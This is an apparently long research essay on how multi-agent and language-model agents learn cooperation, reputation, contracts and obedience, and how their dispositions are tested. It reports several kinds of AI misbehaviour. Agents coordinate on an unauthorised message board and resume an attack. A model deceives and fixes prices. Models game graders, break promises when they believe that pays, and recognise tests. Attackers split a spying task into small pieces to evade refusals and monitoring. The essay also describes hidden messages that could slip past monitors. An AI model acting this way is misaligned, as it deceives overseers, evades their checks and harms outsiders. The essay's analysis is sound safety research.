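*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) used evolution to design the extra reward. A small reward network took every player's recent rewards as input and gave the agent a bonus or penalty. Reinforcement learning trained the agents' policies, while a slower process copied and mutated the reward networks.

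Wang and colleagues gave every agent its own reward network and had the agents that collected the most apples pass theirs on. The networks evolved to be selfish, and they brought no improvement in Cleanup and a moderate one in Harvest. The researchers then gave all five players in an episode the same reward network and judged it by the group's total. This worked about as well as inequity aversion designed by hand. Individual reward networks also worked about as well when the researchers matched cooperative agents with one another.

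Price's equation explains the difference. With random partners, an agent that values others' apples spends time cleaning the river and leaves fewer copies, so the covariance between generosity and fitness is negative. The covariance can become positive if the group's total determines which reward networks get copied, or if generous agents are matched mostly with each other. But matching requires a reliable measure of how cooperative each agent is. Wang and colleagues could calculate one from the game's records, but agents might learn to fake a high score if they benefited from it.

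The evolved networks also differed between the games. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding, while Harvest seemed to need something more complicated. Selection had fitted the motivation to the game, so there is little reason to expect it to produce general benevolence. The group's total reward also leaves out anyone who isn't a player. In Calvano and colleagues' market, two sellers selected for their joint profit would evolve towards high prices, because their customers' losses would not count.

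### Fines and reputations

Changing rewards requires control over how agents are trained. No single developer controls the training of every agent in a market, but rules can apply to all of them.

The simplest rule allows agents to punish one another, but this is not enough to make selfish agents cooperate. McKee and colleagues' selfish agents at first fined one another so often that their total reward was negative. They soon learned to stop fining, but never learned to cooperate. Punishing is itself a social dilemma, because the punisher loses a point for each fine while everyone benefits from better behaviour. Hughes and colleagues' envious agents kept fining because their reward gave each of them an incentive to do so.

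Reputation makes punishment easier, since an agent can punish simply by refusing to help. In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chiva Gil (2026) trained 500 Q-learners that met random partners for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent saw whether its own reputation and its partner's were "good" or "bad". A central judge updated reputations after each round according to one of several social norms.

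| Norm | Helps a good partner | Refuses a good partner | Helps a bad partner | Refuses a bad partner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | Cooperation |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good | Cooperation |
| Image Score | Good | Bad | Good | Bad | Defection |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | Defection |

Under the two norms that worked, Stern Judging and Simple Standing, an agent can refuse to help a bad partner and keep its good reputation. Under the other two, an agent that punishes a defector looks like a defector itself. With the successful norms, once enough agents helped only good partners, the rest quickly did the same. Stern Judging reached this tipping point with fewer such agents than Simple Standing.

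Earlier studies had been more pessimistic about reputation among learning agents. Chiva Gil found that the learning algorithm matters as well as the norm, because agents have to discover the long-term value of a good reputation before defectors take over. Some versions of Q-learning discovered it much more reliably than others.

Stern Judging also punishes anyone who helps an agent with a bad reputation. If the judge makes a mistake, or a faction controls the labels, every agent has a reason to shun the victim and not to defend it. In the experiment the judge saw everything and never lied. Chiva Gil plans to replace it with gossip among the agents, which may be noisy or dishonest. GPT-5.6 Sol's complaint to management about a competitor that had only matched its price illustrates how an agent could abuse such a system.

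### Payments and binding contracts

Agents could also reward one another for cooperating. But voluntary gifts can't change a game's Nash equilibria, because a selfish agent gains nothing by rewarding help it has already received. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) solves this with binding contracts. One agent proposes transfers of reward that depend on what everyone does, and the contract takes effect if all the others accept.

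In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, the contract makes any defector pay 1.5 to the other player.

| Outcome | Rewards without the contract | Rewards with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 and −1 | −1 and −1 |
| One cooperates, one defects | −3 and 0 | −1.5 and −1.5 |
| Both defect | −2 and −2 | −2 and −2 |

With the contract in force, each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Both accept it because without it they would both defect and get −2. In Cleanup, an agent that prefers picking apples can offer another some of its reward for each square of river the other cleans. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the players can see the whole state of the game and write detailed enough contracts, every stable outcome maximises the players' total reward. A stable outcome here is one in which no player relies on a threat it would not carry out.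 In complex games including Cleanup and Harvest, their training method nearly matched or beat a single controller for all the agents.

The proof also implies that the proposing agent can keep the entire gain. In the example, the other player will accept any contract that leaves it with at least −2. The proposer can therefore add a signing fee of 1, leaving itself with 0 and its partner with −2, which is what the partner would have had without a contract. Christoffersen and colleagues call this unfair, though it may not matter for a fleet of robots with one owner.

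People outside the contract have even less protection. In Calvano and colleagues' market, a seller could gain 7.42 by undercutting a rival that charged the monopoly price. A contract with a larger fine for undercutting would keep prices at the monopoly level without any threat of a price war, and would maximize total reward for the two sellers who signed. A developer who offers agents binding contracts therefore has to decide which ones to enforce, as courts do when they refuse to uphold a cartel agreement.

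### A mixture of partners

The pure altruists left a few agents with most of the apples partly because they all had the same target. McKee and colleagues also trained populations whose targets varied around an average. With an average of 75°, agents earned 1,939 in Cleanup, over three times as much as the pure altruists, and equality rose to 0.87. In Harvest they earned 1,168, which was less than the pure altruists earned, but the earnings were spread far more evenly.

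McKee and colleagues attribute the gain to variety in the agents' targets, but their design can't fully separate the effect of variety from that of the average target. They trained no population in which every agent had a target of 75°, so moderately less extreme altruism might explain the gain. They did train both kinds of population at 45°, where variety made little difference (6 against 1 in Cleanup, and 764 against 666 in Harvest, where results varied widely between runs). A wider spread of targets slightly raised the typical agent's reward in Harvest when the average target was high, but had no clear effect in Cleanup. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) still described the link between varied preferences and success with new partners as under-explored.

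The evidence for varying training partners is better in opponent shaping, where Weis and colleagues' agents cooperated only if they had also trained with fixed policies. But agents trained with that mixture learned extortion first, so the order in which agents learn from different partners may matter as much as the variety.

Ngo has proposed moving agents from competitive training to simpler training, which might preserve the skills they learned by competing while weakening the habits. In work by Meulemans and colleagues, agents that had learned extortion did become cooperative when they later trained with each other. But a simpler environment may contain fewer situations where a habit such as hoarding reduces reward, and without such situations the habit would survive.

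### Training for obedience

Ngo's more detailed proposal is to select for obedience. He expects that agents whose reward depends on others' success could still learn to value resources, since resources also help them benefit others. He therefore suggests dividing each task between a planner and a worker. The planner gets detailed instructions for a job too large to do alone. The worker shares the planner's reward but receives only short commands, so it must work out what the planner wants.

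The planner's instructions change during an episode, so the worker benefits from continuing to pay attention to them. Workers also train with many planners on a wide range of tasks, so any other goal a worker might develop will eventually reduce its reward. Ngo proposes strengthening the effect by letting workers see less of the environment than planners do, because a worker that has more information than its planner can sometimes earn more reward by overriding it.

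Ngo worries mainly that workers might learn to obey artificial planners rather than people. Human supervision is too expensive to make up more than a small part of the training. The planner and worker could also develop a private code. One reader suggested penalising messages that don't look like normal English, but pointed out that the first letter of each word could still carry a hidden message.

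A different danger appeared in the July incident at OpenAI, where agents took orders from a self-appointed coordinator and one resumed an attack because another agent had posted "GO". Training a worker to obey many different planners, none of them impostors, would give it no reason to check a planner's identity or authority.

In its account of the incident, OpenAI instead describes new training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. According to Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack*, these are instructions that other agents send outside sanctioned channels. Other environments are meant to keep models within their original task and permissions even after they find exposed credentials or other agents try to persuade them to go further.

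The two aims are compatible if the training includes both real and false authorities and rewards agents for telling them apart. Choosing the examples is difficult. If every false instruction in training arrives on an improvised message board, a model could learn to distrust message boards and still obey an impostor that gets into an official channel. It could also learn to ignore useful warnings, such as one in July, when an agent used the unauthorised board to object to another's proposal to email a dataset's owner and ask for access.

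Distrust would also have done little to stop the agents that founded the board, since they weren't following anyone's instructions. Another part of OpenAI's plan addresses the impossible tasks that led most agents to the board. Its graders will reward models for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

The word "correctly" matters because rewarding every stop would also discourage an agent from trying hard problems. Suppose solving a task earns 1 and stopping earns 0.2 whether or not the task is possible. An agent that gives itself less than a 20% chance of success then does better by stopping. Rewarding only justified stops avoids this, but the grader has to know which tasks are impossible. No OpenAI model had solved 198 ExploitGym tasks, and their failure doesn't prove that any of those tasks is impossible.

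### The price of cooperating first

Guilty, kind and obedient agents can all be exploited. Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, show that some of this risk is unavoidable. They measure safety against $v$, the reward a player can guarantee itself whatever its opponent does. A policy is "$\epsilon$-safe" if its expected reward never falls more than $\epsilon$ below $v$.

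In their prisoner's dilemma, $T = 1$, $R = 0.75$, $P = 0.25$ and $S = 0$, so a player can guarantee itself 0.25 by defecting. If it cooperates with probability $p$ against a defector, it loses $0.25p$ on average. To lose nothing, it must never cooperate first, and two players that follow this policy will defect forever.

They reply that an agent can begin with a tiny risk and then reinvest what it wins. With these payoffs, a player who cooperates loses 0.25 and its partner gains 0.75. Suppose an agent is willing to lose 0.01 in total, and in each round its partner cooperates with the probability the agent used in the round before.

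| Round | Agent's chance of cooperating | Expected cost | Expected return in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 12% | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 36% | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 100% | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The agent risks only its original 0.01 and what the partner has already given it. If the partner turns hostile in round 7, the agent still ends up at most 0.01 worse off than if it had defected throughout. In a long game, the cautious opening reduces the agent's total reward very little, so a policy can be nearly as safe as constant defection and nearly as rewarding as constant cooperation.

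Roman and colleagues' algorithm, ARCTIC, adjusts its risk budget in this way. They compared it with an ordinary learner and with a trusting agent that expects cooperation to be returned. Over 100 rounds, full cooperation would earn each player 75.

| Agent | Score with its own kind | Score against a defector | Defector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 25.01 | 25.00 | 25.01 |
| ARCTIC, no initial budget | 34.12 | 24.82 | 25.56 |
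| ARCTIC, largest initial budget | 45.35 | 24.64 | 26.06 |
| Trusting agent | 55.21 | 9.89 | 70.34 |

With the larger budget, ARCTIC scored 0.18 points lower against a defector but more than 11 points higher with another ARCTIC agent. The gain far outweighs the loss, though the pair still scored well below 75, partly because two cautious agents build trust slowly.

The guarantee requires a long interaction, a known value for $v$ and a clear idea of what counts as cooperating, none of which an agent can take for granted outside simple games. It also protects an agent only against ending up below $v$, so an extortioner that leaves its partner slightly better off than mutual defection would never trigger the safeguard. Roman and colleagues recognise this and leave the problem of getting a fair share to later research.

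### When the rule is gone

Whether cooperation survives the removal of a rule depends partly on whether the agents keep learning. If they do, and defecting once again earns more reward than cooperating, training will tend to bring defection back. A policy that no longer learns can keep cooperating even when defecting would earn more, unless it has also learned to act differently when the rule is absent.

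In Christoffersen and colleagues' design, agents observe the contract, and they play the original game whenever one of them rejects a proposed contract. They therefore learn to cooperate under a contract and defect without one. The incentive to sign depends on this difference, because an agent that expected cooperation anyway would have no reason to accept a contract that required it to give anything up. Taking contracts away from such agents should restore the original dilemma at once.

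If a reputation system fails, whether agents keep cooperating may depend on how it fails. Chiva Gil's agents learned to help partners labelled "good". If the judge that assigns the labels broke and left them all at "good", agents that were no longer learning would presumably keep helping everyone, even defectors. If the labels disappeared, the agents would face a situation they had never seen in training.

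Roman and colleagues trained a trusting agent by adding its reward to its opponent's whenever it had cooperated enough, which gave the opponent a reason to treat it well. The agent's habit of cooperating lasted when they moved it to the ordinary game, where opponents received only their own rewards. In that game, a pair of trusting agents earned more than twice as much as a pair of ordinary learners. But the trusting agent's score of 9.89 against the defector implies that it cooperated in about 60% of rounds with a partner that never did.

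Bowen Baker's agents had a better outcome, since they kept returning favours after selfish rewards replaced their randomly shared ones. The uncertainty in their training may have mattered. Unlike the trusting agent, they could not rely on other agents having a stake in their success, so they had to judge each partner by its behaviour, which they could still do after the shared reward was gone.

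## Testing what the agents have learned

Roman and colleagues did not learn how easily others could exploit their trusting agent until they paired it with a player that always defected. Tests like this keep a policy fixed and change one feature of its situation, which can reveal differences between policies that scored equally in training.

Suppose an agent trains with copies of itself that often return favours. A grader assigns it extra reward for using 1 unit of its own budget to save a copy 3 units, and the agent learns to help every time. At least four dispositions would produce this behaviour. Each test in the table changes one thing about the training situation.

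| Disposition | The partner is a stranger | The partner cannot repay | Helping costs an outsider 5 | The grader stops rewarding help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care about everyone affected | Helps | Helps | Refuses | Helps |
| Care about copies of itself | Refuses | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Help whoever can repay | Helps | Refuses | Helps | Helps |
| Do what the grader rewards | Helps | Helps | Helps | Refuses |

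An agent that helps a stranger could still have any of three of the four dispositions, so one test is rarely enough. Three tests can identify the disposition if the agent has exactly one, but the remaining test is still worth running because an agent may combine dispositions. For example, an agent that won't help strangers or partners that can't repay it probably helps only copies of itself that can return the favour.

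When helping would harm an outsider, a refusal is reassuring. An evaluator who only counted helpful acts would give the most considerate agent the lowest score. But an agent may also fail to help because it can't, like the Hanabi agents whose private codes didn't work with strangers. To rule this out, the evaluator can reward the agent directly for helping a stranger and check whether it succeeds.

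These tests don't reveal which part of training produced a disposition. To find out, a developer has to train a second version without the suspected part and give both versions the same tests. In the closest public example, which was not a controlled one, Anthropic removed the business training from Claude Opus 4.8. The deception disappeared but some price fixing remained, so each behaviour needs its own test.

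Measuring how strongly a trait covaries with reward during training is a cheaper first step than retraining a large model. Soubki and colleagues did this in a toy model small enough to list every prompt and answer. Each answer's trait score stayed the same, so the transmission term in Price's equation was zero, and adding up the covariances from successive updates exactly reproduced how the trait changed throughout training. In a large model, a developer could only estimate the covariance from samples, and an update on one task also changes behaviour on others. The estimate could suggest which part of training to leave out, but it couldn't replace the comparison.

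### Melting Pot

Melting Pot, a collection of games from DeepMind, mainly tests what happens when agents get new partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) motivates it with the example of a self-driving car maker that can't know whether its cars will be a few among many human drivers or most of the traffic, so the cars have to drive well in both cases.

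The agents under test are the "focal" population. Their developer can train them for as long as they like in a "substrate", which is a game's map, objects and rules. For the test, Leibo and colleagues fill some of the places in the game with a "background" population that the focal agents have never met. The substrate and the background population together make a "scenario". The focal agents don't learn during the test, so they have to rely on what they already know.

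Most background agents are themselves trained with reinforcement learning, which takes much less work than designing each test by hand. In Cleanup, for example, Leibo and colleagues wanted a player that cleans the river only when others do. They trained a network to pursue simple goals on request, then wrote a short script that switches between those goals depending on what the other players do. Before using a background agent, they watched it for 10 to 30 episodes to check that it behaved as intended.

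In "visitor" scenarios, focal agents are the minority and often have to pick up local customs. In "resident" scenarios they are the majority, and the scenarios test whether their cooperation survives a few newcomers, such as free riders. A "universalization" scenario puts copies of a single focal agent in every place, to see what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent. One method did well at a chemistry game in training but badly in the universalization scenario, because each of its agents had specialised and relied on others to do the rest.

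The main measure is the average reward of the $m$ focal agents, where $R_i$ is agent $i$'s expected total reward:

$$\bar R_{\text{focal}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{focal}} R_i$$

Games pay out on different scales, so Leibo and colleagues convert this average to a score between 0 for the worst agent and 1 for the best:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\bar R_{\text{focal}} - R_{\text{worst}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{worst}}}$$

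The worst agent is usually one that acts at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter", a selfish agent trained on the test scenario itself.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection from 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, and let players have different roles. It also reports cases where the scale is misleading. In the coin game, acting at random loses many points. If the worst agent gets −100 and the best gets 5, an agent that gets 0 scores 0.95, which looks excellent, but none of the methods tested had learned to cooperate in that game. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat all the others because it stayed out of the way of competent background cooks, while the trained agents interfered.

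### Prosocial agents among strangers

Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning methods, each in a selfish version and a prosocial version that shared reward across the group. Each agent played for a billion steps. The prosocial agents did worse on average than the selfish ones with unfamiliar partners. In Stag Hunt, the prosocial versions of two methods matched the selfish versions in training but came closer to random play in the tests. The prosocial agents had met only cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them.

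The main exception was Cleanup, where only prosocial agents learned to play much better than randomly, because selfish agents rarely clean the river. The 2022 tests had the same overall result, but prosocial agents now did best in Stag Hunt as well as in the prisoner's dilemma and two of the orchard games. Agapiou and colleagues had retuned the learning methods and added scenarios, so it is hard to know what reversed the Stag Hunt result. They conclude that, to do well across the whole collection, agents would need to balance self-interest and prosociality according to the circumstances.

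Whether prosocial training succeeded depends on whose rewards the evaluator counts. The score includes only the focal agents' rewards, so a focal agent that gives up reward to help a stranger only lowers its score. Leibo and colleagues also measured the background agents' rewards in the visitor scenarios, and these were higher on average when the visitors were prosocial. The exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, which the prosocial agents had not learned to play properly. In Chicken, prosocial visitors greatly raised the background agents' rewards but made those rewards slightly more unequal, probably because not every background player found a prosocial visitor to take advantage of.

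### Contests for cooperative agents

In 2023, a contest invited researchers to submit cooperative agents for four Melting Pot games. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which used 51 scenarios they had not seen, and eight beat the best earlier result. The winning entry followed fixed rules rather than learned behavior. Its developers wrote the rules for each game and refined them by watching how they performed.

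In the game Territory, players earn reward from walls they have claimed, and a player that is killed stays out. The winner's agents began by turning and firing their claiming beams in a set sequence. Any neighbour that didn't do the same had to be a background agent, and the winner's agents then tried to get it within range while avoiding its fire. Another team planned for its agents to recognise one another in a berry-growing game by taking on an unpopular colour.

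Trivedi and colleagues show a case in which two focal agents killed the only background agent and then shared the territory peacefully. Suppose three peaceful players would get 10 points each. After the killing, the focal agents get 15 each and the background agent gets nothing, so the focal average rises by half although the total is unchanged. Entries with high focal rewards often left the background agents with little, and the problem was especially severe among entries with fixed rules.

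The organisers had assumed that learning agents wouldn't exploit the difference between focal and background players, and had not considered that people might code the exploitation by hand. They concluded that they should have used several measures of welfare and ranked entries game by game, since the two leading teams ranked highly because of a few games and did very badly in others. In 2021, Leibo and colleagues had proposed measuring the effect on background agents, but the contest ranking did not include that measure. The contest is evidence about selection as much as about agents, because developers kept whatever raised the score, as a training algorithm does, and the score favoured helping insiders at outsiders' expense.

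Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the results to separate social ability from general competence. They used labels for what each scenario demanded, such as returning favours or following a local convention. A statistical model compared each entry's scores with and without each demand to estimate how likely the entry was to have the matching ability. It also estimated how well the entry did when a scenario made none of these demands, and the leading entries stood out mostly on this measure. Some lower-ranked entries showed more reciprocity and convention following. These estimates are rough, because few scenarios tested some of the abilities and the labels predicted some entries' scores poorly.

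A follow-up contest in 2024 used language models in Concordia, a simulation in which agents act by describing in words what they want to do. Every entry ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the 25 teams wrote only the code and prompts around it. The agents haggled over fruit, organised strikes and negotiated an alliance between two villages. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five entries clearly outperformed a simple "rational agent" that the organisers used for comparison. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

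The entry that ranked first against the full set of test scenarios came last in the final, where the five leaders and the rational agent played one another, by the organisers' main rating. Other ways of ranking the finalists put it fourth. The winner had ranked fourth before the final. Its developer had designed it to look for common ground with other agents while still pursuing its own profit. A ranking against one set of partners is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will do with a different set, even when the evaluator has kept both sets out of training.

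Several teams also reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios than in the evaluation, which suggests that they had fitted their agents to the practice partners. The small model is now well out of date and often lost track of its goal, so the low scores are weak evidence of how well current models would cooperate. The overfitting is more likely to recur, because it came from developers tuning their entries against a known set of tests.

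### Reward seeking and varied training

The usual remedy for overfitting is to train with more varied partners and games. This helps against habits that lose reward in some of the new situations, but a reward seeker, an agent that works out what each grader rewards, can earn full reward in all of them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) point out that whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward seeker looks exactly like a model that shares the developers' aims.

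Højmark and colleagues separate the two by changing what the model believes about its grader. They train two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty; in the other, these preferences are swapped. Both copies then do the same work. The more their behaviour differs in the direction of what each copy was taught the grader rewards, the more the model seeks reward. Describing the grader in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model might not believe the description or might recognise a test.

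They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest and could finish only by breaking its promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise if it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise if it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
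| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was the more honest of the two when it believed that honesty earned reward, so an evaluator who tested it only under that belief would have concluded that training had improved its character. The later versions also sided with the grader more often on 14 sets of coding tasks, which used harmless preferences such as a style of quotation mark. When neither party was the grader, the effect of the documents changed little over training, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to everyone's wishes. But the trend varied across tasks, and the similar test on Olmo 3 showed no such effect.

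*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which van der Weij and colleagues published in December 2026, gives a mathematical reason to expect varied training to produce reward seeking. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. Suppose a developer has enough computation for 1,000 training episodes. In a single environment, a habit that works only there and a general strategy each have up to 1,000 chances to earn reward. If the episodes are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local habit has up to 10 chances, while the general strategy still has up to 1,000.

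Multi-agent curricula vary partners for the same reason that other curricula vary tasks, so the prediction may carry over even though neither work studies cooperation. If it does, training with a wide range of partners should weaken private codes and favouritism towards particular co-players, which earn reward only with some partners. It could also strengthen any disposition that earns reward with all partners. These dispositions might include genuine reciprocity, gathering resources (as Ngo expects), and giving the grader what it wants.

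Good results with many different partners are weaker evidence of goodwill than they appear if the same kind of grader scored all of them. Training with varied partners is still useful, because narrow training leaves an agent with habits that fail with unfamiliar partners.

### How developers test language models now

Developers publish few tests of how their models behave in groups. In late August 2026, Anderson found that Vending-Bench Arena was the only multi-agent evaluation in the system cards of new models, apart from some basic tests in the card for Claude Opus 5. Those tests measured what groups of agents can do rather than what they tend to do. A developer who knows how well a team of agents finds software flaws, for instance, still doesn't know whether those agents would join an unauthorised team.

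Tests of single agents can't fill this gap, partly because rare behaviour matters more in a large group. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would start an unauthorised message board. The chance of including at least one such agent is about 1% in a test of 100 separate agents, but about 95% in a group of 30,000, and the others can join once the board exists. A single-agent test might in principle reveal the first agent's tendency, but as Anderson notes, it can't show how the group would develop afterwards.

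A group can also lack a safety property that each of its members has. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that a group of agents may not accept correction even when each agent does. He also describes a hacking group that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers had Claude divide a spying campaign into harmless-looking pieces, then passed the pieces to other Claude agents. Each agent saw too little to refuse, and Anthropic's monitoring missed the pattern. Testing Claude's response to any one piece would not have revealed the problem.

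Models could still recognise better group tests as tests. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models recognising a test even in an evaluation of reward seeking. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 treated the choice between user and grader as a test and submitted the code that users preferred. The researchers picked these transcripts as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

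If the reward seeker in the table of four dispositions recognised the test, it would look like the agent that cares about everyone. It would help strangers and partners that can't repay, and it would refuse to harm outsiders if it guessed that the evaluator disapproved. Removing the reward for helping would expose it only if it believed the reward was really gone. More realistic scenarios make a test harder to spot, but they don't change what the model believes about graders in general.

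Højmark and colleagues suggest that their method could measure other dispositions. To apply it to cooperation, a developer could take a model that had trained in teams and teach one copy that graders penalise harm to outsiders, and another that graders count only the team's result. The developer would then test whether each copy would help a teammate by harming an outsider. If only the first copy refused, the model's consideration for outsiders would depend on how it expected to be graded.
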